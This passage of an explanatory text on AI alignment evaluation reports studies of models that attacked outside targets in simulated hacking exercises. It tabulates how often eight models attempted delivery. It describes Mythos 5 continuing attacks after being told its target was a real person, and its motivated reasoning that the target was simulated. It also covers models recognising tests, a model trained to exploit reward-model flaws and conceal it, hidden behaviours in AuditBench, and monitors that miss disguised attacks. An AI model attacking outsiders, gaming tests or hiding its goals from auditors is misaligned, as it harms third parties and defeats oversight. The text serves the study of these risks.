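Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an isolated case. They created 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it, and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through them several times. Another model played the part of the network and the internet, so no attack could reach anyone. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked in the models' written reasoning for why they held back in other runs:

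| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
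| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, so the count of attacks does not distinguish them, but their written reasoning suggests that they would behave differently if attacking were easier. However, that reasoning comes from the models under investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify it.

They also searched the reasoning for two kinds of suspicion that distort results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real damage, which can make it look worse than it would be in real use. If it thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may hold back and look better than it would be in real use.

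GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent, and each of the others in fewer than 10 percent. Mythos 5 stated in 2 percent of runs that the exercise might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified an alignment test.

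The 45 percent figure can't be taken as the share of runs in which Mythos 5 suspected a test while it worked, because the question itself may have prompted the idea. The 2 percent figure also doesn't show that the model was rarely able to recognize a test. Similarly, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 remarked on being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both of these 2025 models could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

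Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 and suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing tests. Opus 5.5 attacked in none of its 100 exercises. If its motives were no better than Mythos 5's, it might have attacked in 60 percent of the exercises it didn't recognize as tests, which was Mythos 5's overall rate, and in none of the others. By a rough calculation, it would then have had less than a 5 percent chance of never attacking unless it recognized at least about 95 percent of the exercises. That is a lot to assume, but the model could have recognized tests without writing down its suspicions.

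Training on a test creates a similar ambiguity. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test, but not on separate audits of their behavior. The training had apparently taught them how to act in that kind of dilemma, so their good scores were poor evidence of how they would act elsewhere. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task that looked quite unlike the test, reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero. This is better evidence of a general change, because the model had less opportunity to learn the test itself.

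### Telling the model that its target is real

During the original attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise, so it may have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by changing what the model knew about its target.

On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access answered its commands. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of information,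 from no added statements to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be permitted and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking or preparing to attack, and did so in all 25 replays with 16 statements. If those replays were independent, the true rate with 16 statements was at least 89 percent, with 95 percent confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

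These results don't fit every explanation equally well:

| Explanation | Told that the target is real | Also told not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't know that the target was real | Should stop | Should stop |
| It wants to attack for its own sake | Should continue | Should continue |
| It puts the task above outsiders' interests but usually obeys direct orders | Should continue | Should usually stop |
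| It saw through the replay but usually obeys direct orders | Should continue | Should usually stop |
| Result | Continued in 25 of 25 | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The replays are strong evidence against a simple lack of information, and the effect of the direct order is evidence against a desire to attack regardless. The other two explanations remain possible.

The replays put no real maintainer at risk. If Mythos 5 recognized them as simulations, its disregard for the added statements would reveal little about how it treats real people. But recognizing the replays can't fully explain its conduct, because it seldom stated in the 100 exercises that its results were fabricated, and it had carried out the same kind of attack on a real person.

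Järviniemi and colleagues favor a version of the task explanation that they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers sorted these arguments into 15 types. The most common, in 90 percent of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence for either conclusion. In 12 percent of answers, the model took the date 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

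Every bad argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that allowed the attack. If the model had just been careless, some should have favored the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was unsound, but they call their evidence for this indirect because they don't know the details of the training.

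The replays also don't show which of the motives in the behavioral selection model led to the attack. A reward-seeker wants the flag for the reward, while an agent with a patchwork of motives may have a strong one to finish whatever task it has. Another replay could distinguish the two by including a credible statement that the scorer would reject any flag obtained through an outsider. A reward-seeker should then give up the attack, while an agent that simply wants the flag might not. A schemer seems a less natural explanation, since attacking strangers could easily end its deployment.

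The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions also limits what an observer can learn by asking an agent about its preferences. Brown and colleagues' strongest tests of a robot's goal rely on truthful answers. If an observer had asked Mythos 5 only whether the attack was acceptable, its answers would have been most reassuring in the replays where it knew most about its victim, but it attacked in those too. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends on the wording, because only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

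### Looking inside the model and at its training data

Evidence other than behavior can sometimes distinguish between goals that fit the behavior equally well. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a secret goal and challenged four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws that had appeared only in the documents, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

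The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data all found the goal. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that often correspond to recognizable topics. A feature that responds to discussions of reward-model flaws can lead an investigator to documents describing those flaws. The teams also searched the training data directly.

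The result is encouraging because nobody had given the teams a list of candidate goals that included the right one. But it involved only one model and four teams, too few to establish how much each tool contributed. The training data also contained unusually clear clues. A search for odd themes could turn up a description of the flaws the model was exploiting, while a goal that emerges from millions of ordinary rewards may have no such description.

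*AuditBench* (2026) provides a broader comparison, using 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors of 14 kinds, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering users, and not to admit to them when asked. An AI investigator examined each model with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate many varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't improve the investigator's results, evidently because it failed to use that evidence well.

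The two studies need not conflict. Varied prompts work well when a hidden behavior appears in some ordinary conversation that the investigator can come across. They can't expose a model that behaves well in every conversation an investigator can stage. Examining the model's internal activity might expose it, if that activity differs from a well-behaved model's and the investigator can interpret the difference.

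The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how easy it is to find. The *AuditBench* investigator did better with models that had learned their behavior from invented documents than with those that had learned it from example conversations. Training models more thoroughly not to confess also made the behavior harder to find. A goal that arises naturally could be even harder to find. Researchers plant goals that they can put into words, usually with a short, concentrated burst of training, and the auditors know that there is something to find. A natural goal may build up slowly and be a mix of tendencies that is hard to state in a sentence. An audit's success with planted goals therefore measures how well it finds the kinds of goals that researchers think to plant.

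### Whether wider testing can be enough

The case for wider behavioral testing is that it keeps finding problems. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most of its simulated exercises, so its readiness to do so was visible in testing. Searches of existing records can cover far more situations than any set of new tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and evaluations. The search confirmed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and found no others as severe.

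In all four cases, the model was told during the evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. These cases weaken the argument that misbehavior in a simulation doesn't count. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation without being told they are in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which 0.76 percent of its internal traffic showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. They recommend treating misbehavior in tests as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

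But a large search can still miss what it isn't equipped to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look harmless. An agent that deliberately concealed its motives would be harder to catch.

Testers are also limited in the situations they can create. A schemer and an agent with the intended goal behave most differently when they have a real chance to gain lasting power. Testers can't safely offer that chance, so they have to simulate it, and the simulation works only if the agent believes it is real. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape or overturn human control. She adds that good results on companies'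 alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses more than test results to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It also draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, alongside an assessment of their alignment. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

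METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

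Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if they pass all the same tests.
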